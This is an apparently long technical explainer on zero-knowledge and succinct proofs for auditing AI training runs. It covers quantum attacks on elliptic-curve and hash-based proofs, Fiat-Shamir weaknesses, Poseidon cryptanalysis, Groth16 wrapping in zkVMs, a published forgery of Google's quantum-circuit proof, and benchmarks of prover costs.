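The most likely leak is a file stored next to the proof. A trainer might give an auditor the encrypted weights for safekeeping. The cipher may be safe, but the two parties usually agree on its key with *elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman*. The auditor keeps a number s secret and publishes sG, and the trainer picks a number e and stores eG with the file. Both can compute esG and derive the key from it. With s = 20 and e = 6 in a group of order 101, the shared point is 120G, which equals 19G. An attacker who computes s from the auditor's public point can derive the same key. If the auditor uses one public point for all its clients, computing s once lets the attacker decrypt every file they have copied.

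Babbush and colleagues find this weakness in Zcash, which stores encrypted payment details permanently on its blockchain. A quantum attacker who knows the recipient's address could read the amount and the memo years later, even though the proofs reveal nothing. In Litecoin's private payments, the two parties also derive the blinding factors from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, so a quantum attacker can learn the amounts inside perfectly hiding Pedersen commitments. In the running example, anyone who learns r = 5 can subtract 50G from 53G to get 3G. Trainers can avoid the problem by using a post-quantum key exchange from the start, since switching later doesn't protect files that an attacker has already copied.

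Blinding that is too short can also fail. If an attacker knows that both m and r lie between 0 and 9, the exponent 53 and the relation K = 10G leave only m = 3 and r = 5. On a real curve, a 128-bit r would not hide a 64-bit number from an attacker who has the exponent and k, even though there are too many possible pairs to guess. The attacker has one equation with two small unknowns and can solve it quickly. The blinding has to be uniform over the whole range of about 255 bits. Software usually stretches a short random seed into these numbers, so the hiding is only as good as the generator. Shor's algorithm doesn't break generators built on hash functions, but a predictable seed would let anyone undo the blinding.

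No proof system can hide what the statement itself reveals. If the statement identifies the initial model by a plain hash, and the auditor suspects it is one of 200 public checkpoints, the auditor can hash all 200 and look for a match without a quantum computer. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this test, but someone could still run all 200 models on a public test set and compare their scores with the one in the statement.

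## How secure hash-based proofs are against quantum attackers

Hash-based proofs contain no elliptic curve points, so Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to them. Cryptographers call these proofs quantum-resistant for two reasons. First, they have looked for a quantum attack on hashes like SHA-256 that does much better than general-purpose search and haven't found one, though one may still exist. Second, they have proved that a large class of hash-based proofs is secure against quantum attackers if the hash is an ideal random function, which no real hash is. General-purpose quantum search still weakens these proofs, so a system with 100 bits of security against classical attackers has fewer against quantum ones.

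### Quantum search and quantum collision finding

Grover's algorithm, from 1996, speeds up a cheating trainer's search for a message whose Fiat-Shamir challenge lets a false claim pass. For example, the trainer might have four candidate messages, of which only the third gives such a challenge.

1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition in which each candidate has the amplitude 1/2. The square of the amplitude, 1/4, is the probability that a measurement returns that candidate.
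2. It evaluates the hash on the superposition and flips the sign of the lucky candidate. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4.
3. It replaces each amplitude a with 2·(1/4) − a, which gives 0, 0, 1 and 0. A measurement now returns the third candidate with certainty.

If one of N candidates is lucky, the computer repeats steps 2 and 3 about √N times. Finding an input with a given 256-bit hash therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations instead of 2²⁵⁶. If a challenge is lucky with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, finding a lucky one takes about 2⁵⁰ evaluations instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

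These evaluations have to run one after another. If each took one millisecond, a figure assumed for illustration, 2⁵⁰ of them would take about 36,000 years. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, compared with a million times for classical computers, because each quantum computer needs as many evaluations as the square root of the number of candidates in its share. The million quantum computers would forge the 100-bit proof in 36 years, or in 13 days if each evaluation took a microsecond.

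A trainer could also look for a collision, which would let it open one Merkle leaf to two different values. For a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ hash evaluations on a classical computer. The quantum algorithm of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp stores about 2⁸⁵ hashes in a table, then uses Grover's algorithm to find another input whose hash is in the table. A random input's hash is in the table with probability 2⁸⁵/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹⁷¹, so the search takes about another 2⁸⁵ evaluations. Ivezic (2026) notes in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* that this count relies on heavy assumptions about quantum memory. The table would hold more than 10²⁷ bytes, and the computer would have to read it in superposition. An attacker who could build 2⁸⁵ memory cells might do better with 2⁸⁵ simple classical processors, which would find a collision after about 2⁴³ evaluations each.

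An attacker who finds a lucky challenge can forge only one proof and has to search again to forge another, whereas a single run of Shor's algorithm on a KZG reference string gives a permanent backdoor.

Quantum search also affects secrecy. Unlike with a properly blinded curve commitment, how well an unopened Merkle leaf hides the weights depends on the strength of the hash and the length of the random string in the leaf. If that string has 128 bits, an attacker who guesses the weights could confirm the guess with about 2⁶⁴ quantum evaluations of the hash. A 256-bit string raises this to about 2¹²⁸.

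### Why the classical security proofs fail

The *quantum random oracle model* (QROM) replaces the hash with a function chosen uniformly at random. *Succinct Arguments for QMA in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Chiesa and Hu, 2026) defines this function as having λ-bit outputs and allows all parties, including malicious ones, to query it in superposition.

In the classical version of the model, a security proof can use the list of the trainer's queries. In the earlier Merkle tree over 0, 1, 2 and 0, the root is r = H(m₁, m₂). An observer who sees r finds the query that returned it, which gives m₁ and m₂, and then the queries that returned those two, which give the four committed entries. The observer knows these entries before any challenge exists, and can work out how likely a false claim is to pass.

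A quantum trainer can put every possible input into a single query, in superposition. Copying the query into a list would measure it, destroying the superposition and changing what the trainer does next. Security proofs without a random oracle usually rely instead on *rewinding*, in which the trainer is run until it answers, then returned to an earlier state and given a different question. This fails too, because reading the first answer can disturb the state that has to be restored. Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* that the problem is particularly severe for succinct arguments, where all known rewinding proofs have to record many answers.

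In 2019, Mark Zhandry published a way to record superposition queries, called the *compressed oracle*. The observer starts with every output of the random function in an equal superposition of all values, which the trainer can't distinguish from a random function fixed in advance. Outputs that the queries haven't affected stay in that superposition, so the observer stores only the others, in a database with at most t entries after t queries. The database is itself in superposition, and the trainer can remove an entry by undoing a query, but the observer can still calculate how likely the database is to contain a collision or a lucky challenge.

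If a new output helps the attacker with probability ε, one query can increase the amplitude of success by about √ε. Amplitudes add, so after t queries the amplitude is at most about t√ε, and the probability of success is at most its square, about t²ε. For collisions, a new output can match any of up to t earlier ones, so each query increases the amplitude by at most about √(t/2^λ). The probability of finding a collision after t queries is therefore at most about t³/2^λ.

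### What the theorem requires of a 100-bit system

Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner used the compressed oracle in 2019 to prove that hash-based succinct arguments are secure in the QROM. In their theorem, an attacker who makes t queries forges a proof with probability of order at most

t²ε + t³/2^λ.

Here ε is the soundness error of the underlying interactive proof. For protocols with many rounds, such as FRI, ε bounds the chance that, in any single round, a prover with a false claim moves from a state where the verifier would almost certainly reject to one where it might accept. The classical counterpart is tε + t²/2^λ. Both quantum terms match the algorithms above, so a better security proof could not lower them by much. Chiesa and Hu obtain a collision term of the same form, up to polynomial factors, for tree commitments to quantum data.

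For t = 2⁶⁴ queries and a 256-bit hash, the collision term is 2¹⁹²/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻⁶⁴, so the hash is long enough. The difficulty comes from the other term, 2¹²⁸·ε. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Soundness error ε | Classical bound | Quantum bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻³⁶ | Above 1, so no guarantee |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | About 1, so no guarantee |
| 2⁻¹⁹² | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻⁶³ |

Getting from the first row to the last requires more FRI queries and a larger field for the challenges. Under the earlier assumptions, with rate 1/4 and one bit per query, opening the 4096×4096 matrix would take 192 queries instead of 100. Each field element would be eight Baby Bear numbers instead of five, and the opening would grow from about 420 KB to about 1 MB. Grinding also adds half as many bits of security, since 20 bits of it multiply the work of a quantum search by only 2¹⁰.

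Whether a trainer needs the last row depends on how many evaluations an attacker could make in sequence. At a millisecond each, 2⁶⁴ evaluations would take about 585 million years. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, a million machines each running for 36,000 years would together have about one chance in 256 of forging a proof. So 128 classical bits look adequate against any plausible machine, although the theorem gives no guarantee at 2⁶⁴ queries. The 100 bits that the Ethereum Foundation accepts for now are a weaker choice for a proof that must last decades.

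### Showing that a quantum trainer knows the weights

For knowledge soundness in the QROM, the extractor (the algorithm that recovers the witness) can use the compressed oracle's database. Chiesa and Hu cite a 2022 result that for the simplest commitment, the hash of a message, an extractor can recover the message from this database without rewinding.

The 2019 theorem covered knowledge too, but only for attackers who fix the statement before they query the hash. A trainer can try many checkpoints, and the checkpoint's fingerprint is part of the statement, so the trainer can change the statement after querying the hash. *How to Prove Post-Quantum Security for Succinct Non-Interactive Reductions* (Chiesa, Di and colleagues, 2025) proves extraction against such adaptive attackers. Its theorem covers hash-based reductions, which turn one claim into another and are used to combine proofs of distributed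 computations. The paper also shows that the classical round-by-round condition, already established for many protocols, implies the quantum condition the theorem requires. *Fischlin's transform* is an alternative to Fiat-Shamir, designed so that the prover's hash queries reveal the witness to an extractor. *Security of the Fischlin Transform in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) shows that this extraction still works against quantum attackers.

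Cryptographers can prove a live audit secure without a random oracle. In Kilian's protocol, the trainer commits to a long proof with a Merkle tree and opens the positions that the auditor asks for. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* proves the protocol secure against quantum attackers if the hash is *collapsing*, meaning that an attacker who holds a superposition of inputs with the same hash can't tell whether someone has measured the input. The security proof uses a new rewinding procedure to question the attacker repeatedly. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to protocols with any number of rounds. Both results apply only when the trainer and auditor interact, so they don't cover an archived proof that someone checks years later.

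### Programs that predict their own challenge

A program can contain the code for SHA-256, but it cannot contain a description of a random oracle. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this difference to break Fiat-Shamir for a popular type of argument based on GKR, the layered sumcheck protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Virgo, Libra and Hyrax also use some form of GKR. The attack works for every concrete hash function and needs no quantum computer.

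In GKR, the auditor starts by comparing the claimed outputs with the true ones at a random point. Suppose a program has two outputs, the trainer claims that both are 0, and all arithmetic is modulo 7.

1. The malicious program contains a copy of the Fiat-Shamir hash. It receives the witness, computes the commitment to it, and hashes that commitment together with everything else the real hash covers. It now knows the auditor's random point, say 3.
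2. The program outputs 4 and 5. The line through these outputs is 4 + X, which is 0 at X = 3.
3. The line through the claimed outputs is 0 everywhere, so the two lines agree at 3. From here on, the trainer can follow the protocol honestly.

The trainer doesn't have to search for a lucky challenge, so a longer hash or a larger field doesn't prevent the attack. Khovratovich and his co-authors also showed how to rewrite any program so that it still computes the same function but lets the attacker produce an accepted proof of a false output.

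For training claims, the attack requires the trainer to control the program. If the auditor writes the training procedure or takes it from a public standard, the trainer cannot insert the copy of the hash. If the trainer supplies the code, the auditor has to inspect it, but an embedded hash isn't suspicious in itself because an honest program may hash the dataset to check its fingerprint.

Schneier (2025) replied in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the situations are "still highly contrived", but that the result rules out general security proofs for Fiat-Shamir. In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) has since extended the attack to systems that convert a program into equations before proving them. Variants of Spartan and of the hash-based system Aurora are vulnerable if the conversion is expressive enough. Fenzi proposes deriving the first challenge from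 the generated equations instead of the program, and proves that the whole system is then secure if the underlying protocol is secure for fixed equations.

Curve-based provers also use Fiat-Shamir, so switching to one doesn't avoid the problem. Ordinary programming errors are probably a more immediate danger for both families. Ivezic reports that in March 2026 the security firm OtterSec found that six systems for proving program execution left required data out of the Fiat-Shamir hash.

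### Poseidon and the choice of hash

Poseidon and its successor Poseidon2 are the most widely used hashes designed for efficient proofs. According to Ivezic, proving one SHA-type compression in a conventional prime-field system takes tens of thousands of equations, compared with hundreds for Poseidon. A common version of Poseidon works on 16 numbers of 31 bits. In each of its 28 rounds, it adds constants, cubes some or all of the numbers, and mixes them with a matrix. Attackers can exploit this simplicity by writing the hash as polynomial equations. Each round can triple their degree, so it is at most 729 after six rounds but can reach about 2 × 10¹³ after 28.

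The Ethereum Foundation has offered prizes for attacks on Poseidon since 2024. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026), by one of Poseidon's designers, summarizes the results up to May 2026. Researchers solved challenges with fewer rounds than the recommended versions. A team at ETH Zurich found a way to skip about t/4 full rounds of Poseidon2, where t is how many numbers the hash has in its state. The attack uses the matrix that makes Poseidon2 fast. It doesn't break the recommended versions, but it reduces their safety margin enough that the programme returned to the original Poseidon, whose matrix rules out skipping four rounds. The forum post *Poseidon2b is secure!* replies that the main method applies to wide states of 12 to 24 numbers, and that a claim about security only makes sense for fixed parameters.

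In April 2026, someone claimed a $32,000 prize for finding two inputs to the full original Poseidon whose outputs agree in the first three numbers. This is less alarming than it sounds, because three numbers have about 93 bits, so a plain birthday search would find such a pair after about 2⁴⁶ evaluations. As of May, nobody had claimed the prize for matching four numbers.

In *Midpoint Reset*, Jo (2026) constructed a collision in all 16 output numbers of the full 28-round hash, but only by choosing the matrix after the round constants were fixed. The matrix passes the prescribed checks, so a trainer allowed to choose it could build a trapdoor into a proof system that supposedly has no secret setup. The auditor should insist on published standard parameters.

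Estimates of how much computation an attack on full Poseidon would take are still changing. *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) reports experiments that contradict a standard type of estimate for some instances. According to Ivezic, the AI model Claude Mythos Preview improved attacks on Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, but Anthropic has not released a paper on this. Ivezic also writes that nobody has published a practical break of a recommended full-round version. But in May, Khovratovich still described Poseidon's quantum and Fiat-Shamir security as "largely unexplored", which is a serious gap for a proof meant to stay secure after quantum computers break elliptic curves.

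The Ethereum Foundation decided in August 2026 to drop Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer, mainly because newer provers handle ordinary hashes quickly. Ivezic reports that Flock, a prototype that computes in binary fields, proves 82,100 BLAKE3 compressions per second on one laptop core. At that speed, proving the 9,216 Merkle-path hashes in the 128-query opening estimated earlier would take about a tenth of a second. Flock's developers advise against using it in production, and the stronger proximity-gap results don't cover binary fields.

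In November, an Ethereum Foundation team recommended Keccak-256 as Ethereum's core post-quantum hash. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* reports that BLAKE3 was faster but less studied, and that SHA-256 lacks random-oracle properties that some hash-based signatures need. For example, someone who knows a secret message's length and SHA-256 hash can compute the hash of certain longer messages without knowing the secret. Published collision attacks reach 38 of SHA-256's 64 rounds but only 5 of Keccak-256's 24, according to Head Topics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security*. A trainer who needs a proof to last could also use Keccak-256 and accept slower proving.

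## Wrapping a hash-based proof in a pairing-based one to shrink it

Developers often combine the two families. A trainer can make a STARK, use Groth16 to prove that a verifier accepted it, and send the auditor only the Groth16 proof. This *wrapping* shrinks the proof from about 200 kilobytes to about 260 bytes. But an attacker who can forge Groth16 proofs doesn't need a STARK, so the STARK's quantum resistance doesn't protect an auditor who sees only the Groth16 proof.

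### From many segment proofs to one small proof

Wrapping is common in *zkVMs*, virtual machines that output a succinct proof that a program ran correctly. The trainer writes the program in a language like Rust and compiles it into instructions for a simple processor, instead of turning it into equations by hand. RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes how one such machine makes its proofs.

1. The zkVM runs the program, cuts the execution into segments, and makes a STARK for each segment.
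2. The prover runs the STARK verifier on each segment's proof and makes a new STARK showing that the verifier accepted. Checking the new proof takes the same time however long the segment was.
3. The prover merges these proofs in pairs. Each merged STARK shows that the verifier accepted both of its predecessors. In the end, a single STARK of about 200 kB covers the whole execution.
4. The prover makes this STARK once more with a hash that works on 254-bit numbers, because Groth16's equations on the curve BN254 use numbers of that size.
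5. Groth16 proves that the STARK verifier accepted the result.

SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, works similarly and cuts executions into pieces of about 2²² instructions. A program with a billion instructions would give 239 pieces, and merging them in pairs would take 238 merges in eight rounds. According to Polygon, which uses a similar process, its first STARKs are fast to produce but large because they have many columns and little redundancy in their encoding. The later ones are smaller because they only have to cover a verifier's short computation, so the prover can use more redundancy and therefore needs fewer queries.

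Succinct's *Proof Types* lists SP1's Groth16 proof at about 260 bytes, which matches three curve points with both coordinates written out (256 bytes) plus a four-byte tag. SP1 can also wrap with PLONK, another pairing-based system. The PLONK proof is 868 bytes and takes about 90 seconds longer to produce than the STARK alone. Succinct says PLONK proving takes three to four times as much computation as Groth16, so a Groth16 wrapper should add roughly 20 to 30 seconds on the same machine. The added time doesn't grow with the program, because the wrapper always checks a single STARK of fixed size.

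Developers wrap proofs mainly to reduce the cost of verifying them on blockchains. Ethereum charges users for computation and data in units called *gas*, and checking SP1's Groth16 proof takes about 270,000 units. Each nonzero byte in a transaction costs at least 16 units, so just posting a 200 kB STARK would cost about 3.2 million.

Wrapping also removes an inconvenience of Groth16, which normally needs a new setup for every system of equations. The wrapper's equations always describe the same STARK verifier, and the program's fingerprint is a public input, so one ceremony covers all programs. Eighteen people, six of them from Succinct, contributed to SP1's ceremony. Users who don't trust it can choose PLONK, which reuses a larger ceremony run by the company Aztec. According to L2BEAT, a site that monitors blockchain projects, SP1's version of PLONK uses KZG, so its security also depends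 on a secret that the participants had to destroy. Succinct's page on proof types nevertheless describes PLONK as needing no trusted setup.

### What the outer proof guarantees

A wrapped proof is meant to show that the prover knows a STARK that the verifier accepts for a given program and output. The Groth16 forgery described earlier uses the verification key and the public inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to make a STARK or run the program. Since one key covers all programs, a single quantum computation would let an attacker forge wrapped proofs about any program, including training programs written years after the ceremony.

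RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* lists both of the company's STARK provers as quantum-safe, but not the Groth16 wrapper. Attackers without a quantum computer can also target whichever layer is weakest. RISC Zero estimates 96 bits of security for the segment proofs, 99 for the merged proofs and at least 99 for the wrapper. The STARK figures rest on the conjecture that the best known attack is the best possible one.

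"Quantum-safe" here means only that Shor's algorithm doesn't apply. A quantum search against 96 bits needs about 2⁴⁸ hash evaluations. If each evaluation takes one millisecond, as assumed earlier, a million quantum computers would finish in about nine years.

ProveKit is a toolkit that makes proofs with WHIR and can wrap them in Groth16. Its *Security and trust model* document advises developers who worry about quantum attackers to check the WHIR proof directly and not use the Groth16 wrapper as a "long-term cryptographic anchor".

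### Keeping the inner proof

An auditor could accept the outer proof now and store the STARK to check when quantum computers arrive. A trainer who forged the outer proof would have no valid STARK to hand over. The auditor should get the STARK at the start, because a trainer asked for it ten years later can claim to have lost it, and an honest trainer may really have lost it.

Archiving the STARK also helps if someone finds a bug in the STARK verifier. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that older versions of SP1 didn't always enforce a flag confirming that a proof covered the complete execution. An auditor with the stored STARK may be able to repeat the check using corrected software, whereas the Groth16 proof shows only that the faulty verifier accepted some STARK proof.

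Storing the STARK protects against quantum attackers only if the STARK itself doesn't use elliptic curves, and SP1's does. The pieces of an execution share a memory, so SP1 has to show that each piece reads what an earlier piece wrote. It assigns curve points to the reads and writes and checks that they cancel out. Someone who can compute discrete logarithms could look for false reads whose points also cancel. Succinct's *Security Model* states this assumption and estimates at least 100 bits of security against known attacks. Shor's algorithm would break the curve, however, so an archived SP1 proof would be vulnerable even without its wrapper. RISC Zero and ProveKit list no such assumption for their inner proofs.

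The inner proof may also reveal more than the outer one. SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge, so a trainer who shared one could expose information about the weights. RISC Zero's STARKs are designed to hide all private data, but the company has not written a mathematical proof that they do. Succinct claims on its blog that a new method called VEIL makes hash-based proofs zero-knowledge and adds only 3% to prover time.

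If the auditor checks both proofs immediately, the Groth16 proof adds almost no security, because anyone who could forge the STARK could wrap the forgery without breaking Groth16. It might catch a bug in the auditor's STARK verifier if the wrapper's version doesn't have the same bug. Accepting either proof is much worse than requiring both. Ivezic's *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (2026) recommends that blockchains run an old and a new verifier side by side while they migrate, but warns that once one format is broken, a system that accepts either still accepts forgeries.

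### Who needs a few hundred bytes

An inspectorate that receives one proof per training run gains little from wrapping it. A thousand runs would produce 200 MB of RISC Zero's STARKs or 260 kB of Groth16 proofs. Both are small compared with a single checkpoint of 13 billion weights, which takes up 26 GB at two bytes per weight.

On a public ledger, thousands of computers must download and check each proof. *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution* considers a version of Ethereum where each of these computers checks several proofs per block, in case one proof system has a bug. Three 300 KiB proofs per block would add nearly a megabyte every 12 seconds, or about 2.4 terabytes a year. Three Groth16 proofs per block would add about 2 gigabytes a year.

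Yet even Ethereum's developers want to stop depending on such wrappers. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for proofs under 300 KiB that don't rely on wrappers with a trusted setup. In December 2025, it set an interim target of 100 bits of provable security with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, ahead of its target for the end of that year. A public registry of training runs could avoid most of the cost by storing only a 32-byte hash of each STARK on the ledger and keeping the proof itself elsewhere. It would need the small proof only if a contract had to act on the result automatically, for instance by releasing a payment.

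The table compares published proof sizes at different security levels, so the comparison is only rough. The lattice figure comes from The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*, which reports a claim by the investment firm a16z's crypto arm about its own system, Lattice Jolt.

| Proof | What it covers | Size | Forgeable with Shor's algorithm |
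|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 wrapper (SP1) | Any program | About 260 bytes | Yes |
| PLONK wrapper with KZG (SP1) | Any program | About 868 bytes | Yes |
| Lattice-based proof (Lattice Jolt) | Any program | Under 100 kB | No known attack |
| STARK before wrapping (RISC Zero) | Any program | About 200 kB | No known attack |
| KZG-based proof without a wrapper (Xia and colleagues) | One transformer block | 0.90–0.96 MB | Yes |

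The proof in the last row is larger than the STARK because the auditor receives the sumcheck messages and all the openings. A KZG commitment is very small, but the whole proof can be that small only if a further proof, such as a wrapper, replaces everything else.

### Google's proof about its own quantum circuits

The most prominent wrapped proof so far is the one Babbush and colleagues published in March 2026 to support their claims about secret quantum circuits. Their program, run in SP1, simulates a circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers, and counts the operations. As usual, SP1 proved the pieces of the run with STARKs, compressed those into a single STARK, and wrapped it in a Groth16 proof on a pairing-friendly curve. They wrapped it mainly for secrecy, since SP1's STARKs could have leaked information about the circuit. They published only the outer proof, which a quantum computer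 could forge.

The proof covers only part of the headline result. It shows that the circuit adds two curve points correctly on at least 99% of inputs, because a less accurate circuit would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most about 2⁻¹³⁰. One of the two circuits uses at most 2.7 million *Toffoli gates*, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates take a lot of resources to run on quantum hardware. A full attack needs 28 point additions, each with about 200,000 more Toffoli gates to look up precomputed points, for a total of about 81 million. Babbush and colleagues calculated this total outside the proof.

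Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026) criticizes this gap and notes that the estimate of under half a million physical qubits assumes hardware nobody has built at that scale. It lists modular inversion among the unproven parts, but the proof does cover inversion because it is a step within point addition.

Reviewers found serious faults in the program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used two bugs to get Google's original verification code to accept its proof of an impossible circuit.

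- The program had 18 types of operation, numbered 0 to 17, and looked each one up in two tables, once to count it and once to carry it out. To save proving time, it didn't check that the numbers in the secret circuit were valid. With a number beyond the end of the counting table, it skipped the counter and went straight to carrying out the gate.
- The program allowed a Toffoli gate to use the same qubit q for all three positions. The gate then replaces q with q XOR (q AND q), which is always 0. Real quantum gates have to be reversible, so none of them can erase a qubit like this.

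The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates for a circuit that actually carried out almost 6 million Toffoli gates. Google's proofs listed at least 1,175 qubits, 17 million operations and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits considers Google's scientific claims unaffected. The revised paper has a new verification key, but anyone who still accepts the old key would accept the forgery.

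SP1 and Groth16 both worked as designed. Succinct requires programs to be memory-safe and to treat private inputs as untrusted, and Google's program did neither consistently. A program that counts operations in a secret training run could have the same problem. If operations with an invalid type skipped the counter, the trainer could report almost no computation for a run of any size. Storing the inner STARK or avoiding elliptic curves wouldn't help, because the proof would correctly show that the faulty program had run. An auditor has to review the program and test it with malformed inputs.

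People needed to rely on Google's proof for only a short time. In June 2026, about two months after its publication, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that need similar resources. Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, had not expected the circuits to stay secret through the year, because the main technique appeared in the team's earlier papers. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) now favours open publication. Anyone can check Schrottenloher's circuits without relying on a wrapper. If a training run's weights and data stay secret, auditors would have to keep relying on the original proof.

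## What proving a training step costs in each family

A curve-based prover takes two to four minutes on one GPU to prove a single low-rank fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that runs a large language model end to end, so there is no comparable figure for that family. In the closest comparison, which covers one transformer block, the hash-based version was about a third faster, but most of the gain probably came from working with smaller numbers.

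### Where the prover's time goes

The trainer first rebuilds the witness by running the step again in the finite field and keeping every intermediate value. This is slow because GPUs get their speed from units that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A field element for the curve BN254 has 254 bits, so a GPU stores it as eight 32-bit words. Multiplying two elements takes 8 × 8 = 64 word multiplications, and reducing the result modulo the field's prime takes about 64 more.

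The trainer then uses sumcheck to prove the matrix products. In each round, the trainer processes a table of all remaining terms and halves its size, so all the rounds together handle less than twice as many entries as the first one. The operations are simple but very numerous.

Functions like the softmax need the lookup tables described earlier. Suppose the committed values are 2, 2 and 5, and the table contains 2, 5 and 7. The trainer first commits to how often it used each entry, here 2, 1 and 0 times. The auditor then picks a random β, say 3 modulo 17, and the trainer uses sumcheck to show that

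1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) + 0/(β + 7).

Both sides equal 12 modulo 17. If the third value were 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would be 16. In a real table, each entry combines an input with its correct output. VeriLoRA, a prover for low-rank fine-tuning, uses tables with 65,536 entries and splits each softmax input into five pieces, looking up each piece separately.

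The prover in *zkDL* avoids tables for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It splits each input Z into an absolute value Z′ and a bit S that is 1 if Z isn't negative. Then Z = Z′(2S − 1), the output is Z′S, and the gradient passed back is the incoming gradient times S. For Z = −3, Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both 0. The trainer must also prove that Z′ isn't negative, because otherwise Z′ = −3 and S = 1 would let −3 through unchanged. With this method, proving a training step on 64 images takes under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Language models mostly use smoother functions that can't be split this way.

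The prover's remaining work is to commit to the weights and intermediate values and then open the commitments. The two families differ mostly in how they do this and in the size of the numbers they use.

### Adding curve points or encoding and hashing

The 4096×4096 matrix from earlier has 16.8 million entries. To commit to it on a curve, the trainer sums curve points weighted by those entries. The usual method cuts each 254-bit entry into 16 pieces and groups the points by the value of each piece, so each entry takes about 16 point additions instead of several hundred. The whole matrix takes 268 million additions, each with about 11 multiplications of 254-bit numbers. In total, this takes at least 190 billion multiplications of 32-bit words.

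A hash-based prover working in a 31-bit field at rate 1/4 extends the matrix to 67 million values using a number-theoretic transform, the finite-field version of the Fourier transform. This takes about 870 million single-word multiplications. The prover then hashes the extended values, which total 268 megabytes. If 16 values share a leaf, building the Merkle tree takes about 8 million calls to BLAKE3.

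By this count, the hash-based commitment needs about 200 times fewer multiplications, but the difference in running time is smaller. If the weights are 16-bit integers, 15 of the 16 pieces of each entry are zero, so the curve-based work falls to about 12 billion word multiplications. Memory delays also take up much of the encoding time.

Xia and colleagues measured this on A100 GPUs by timing seven basic operations: sums of curve points, number-theoretic transforms, sumcheck, lookups, hashing, encoding, and plain field multiplication. They compared each with the card's top speed for copying data or carrying out integer instructions. Summing curve points used only 15–23% of the copying speed because it required long chains of big-number arithmetic. Reed–Solomon encoding used 74–76%, so faster arithmetic would hardly speed it up. Sumcheck in its simplest form fully used the card's integer units,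 although earlier work had treated it as limited by memory too. Lookups used at most 5% of the copying speed because they require a division for every value, and the GPU's threads repeatedly had to wait for each other while sharing that work.

Specialized hardware can speed up individual operations far more than whole proofs. Xia and colleagues cite a design for reconfigurable chips that makes hash-based commitments up to 264 times faster than CPU software, but a complete prover built around it achieved only a 3.85-fold speedup. Only three of the 20 accelerators they reviewed came with a test on a neural network, and all three used image networks.

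### Six provers compared

Xia and colleagues timed whole proofs from six public provers and sorted the time into categories such as witness generation, lookups and opening. For each configuration, they usually took the median of three runs after one warm-up run. Because the provers use different fields, security levels and rounding, the shares of time in the table are more comparable than the absolute times.

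| Prover and task | Proving time | Largest costs |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | Opening 36%, witness 32% |
| zkLLM, same layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | Witness 44%, opening 26% |
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning step at 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 38.0 s | Opening 47%, then lookups |
| VeriLoRA, same model, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | Lookups up to 39%, opening 26% |
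| DeepProve, inference at 270 million parameters, 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | Lookups mixed with sumcheck 45–63%, commitment 18–25% |
| Expander, one transformer block, CPU | 9.3–14.2 s | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, part of a transformer block, CPU | 400 s | Commitment 56% |
| VeriDP, differentially private training step at 102,000 parameters, CPU | 10.6 s | Almost nothing for commitment or witness |

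The percentages for DeepProve cover all its GPU runs. Commitment and opening together take from almost nothing to more than half of the proving time, so a faster commitment scheme would help some provers much more than others. In VeriLoRA's 64-token step, eliminating the opening time would cut proving time from 38 to about 20 seconds. Any further speedup would have to come from sumcheck, lookups and the witness.

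In VeriLoRA, opening the fixed base weights takes about 11.5 seconds whether the input has 64 or 2,048 tokens. Over the same range, the time to open the intermediate values rises from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Long inputs therefore spread the time spent on the weights over more tokens, but they add work in proportion to everything the model computes.

Memory limits can prevent a proof from running at all. A 13-billion-parameter fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens used up to 56 GB of GPU memory, too much for a 40 GB card. DeepProve needed 260 GB of system memory for 1,024 tokens, even with a small model. On a GPU, DeepProve also needed five to eight minutes of one-time preparation, longer than the proof itself took for a 64-token input.

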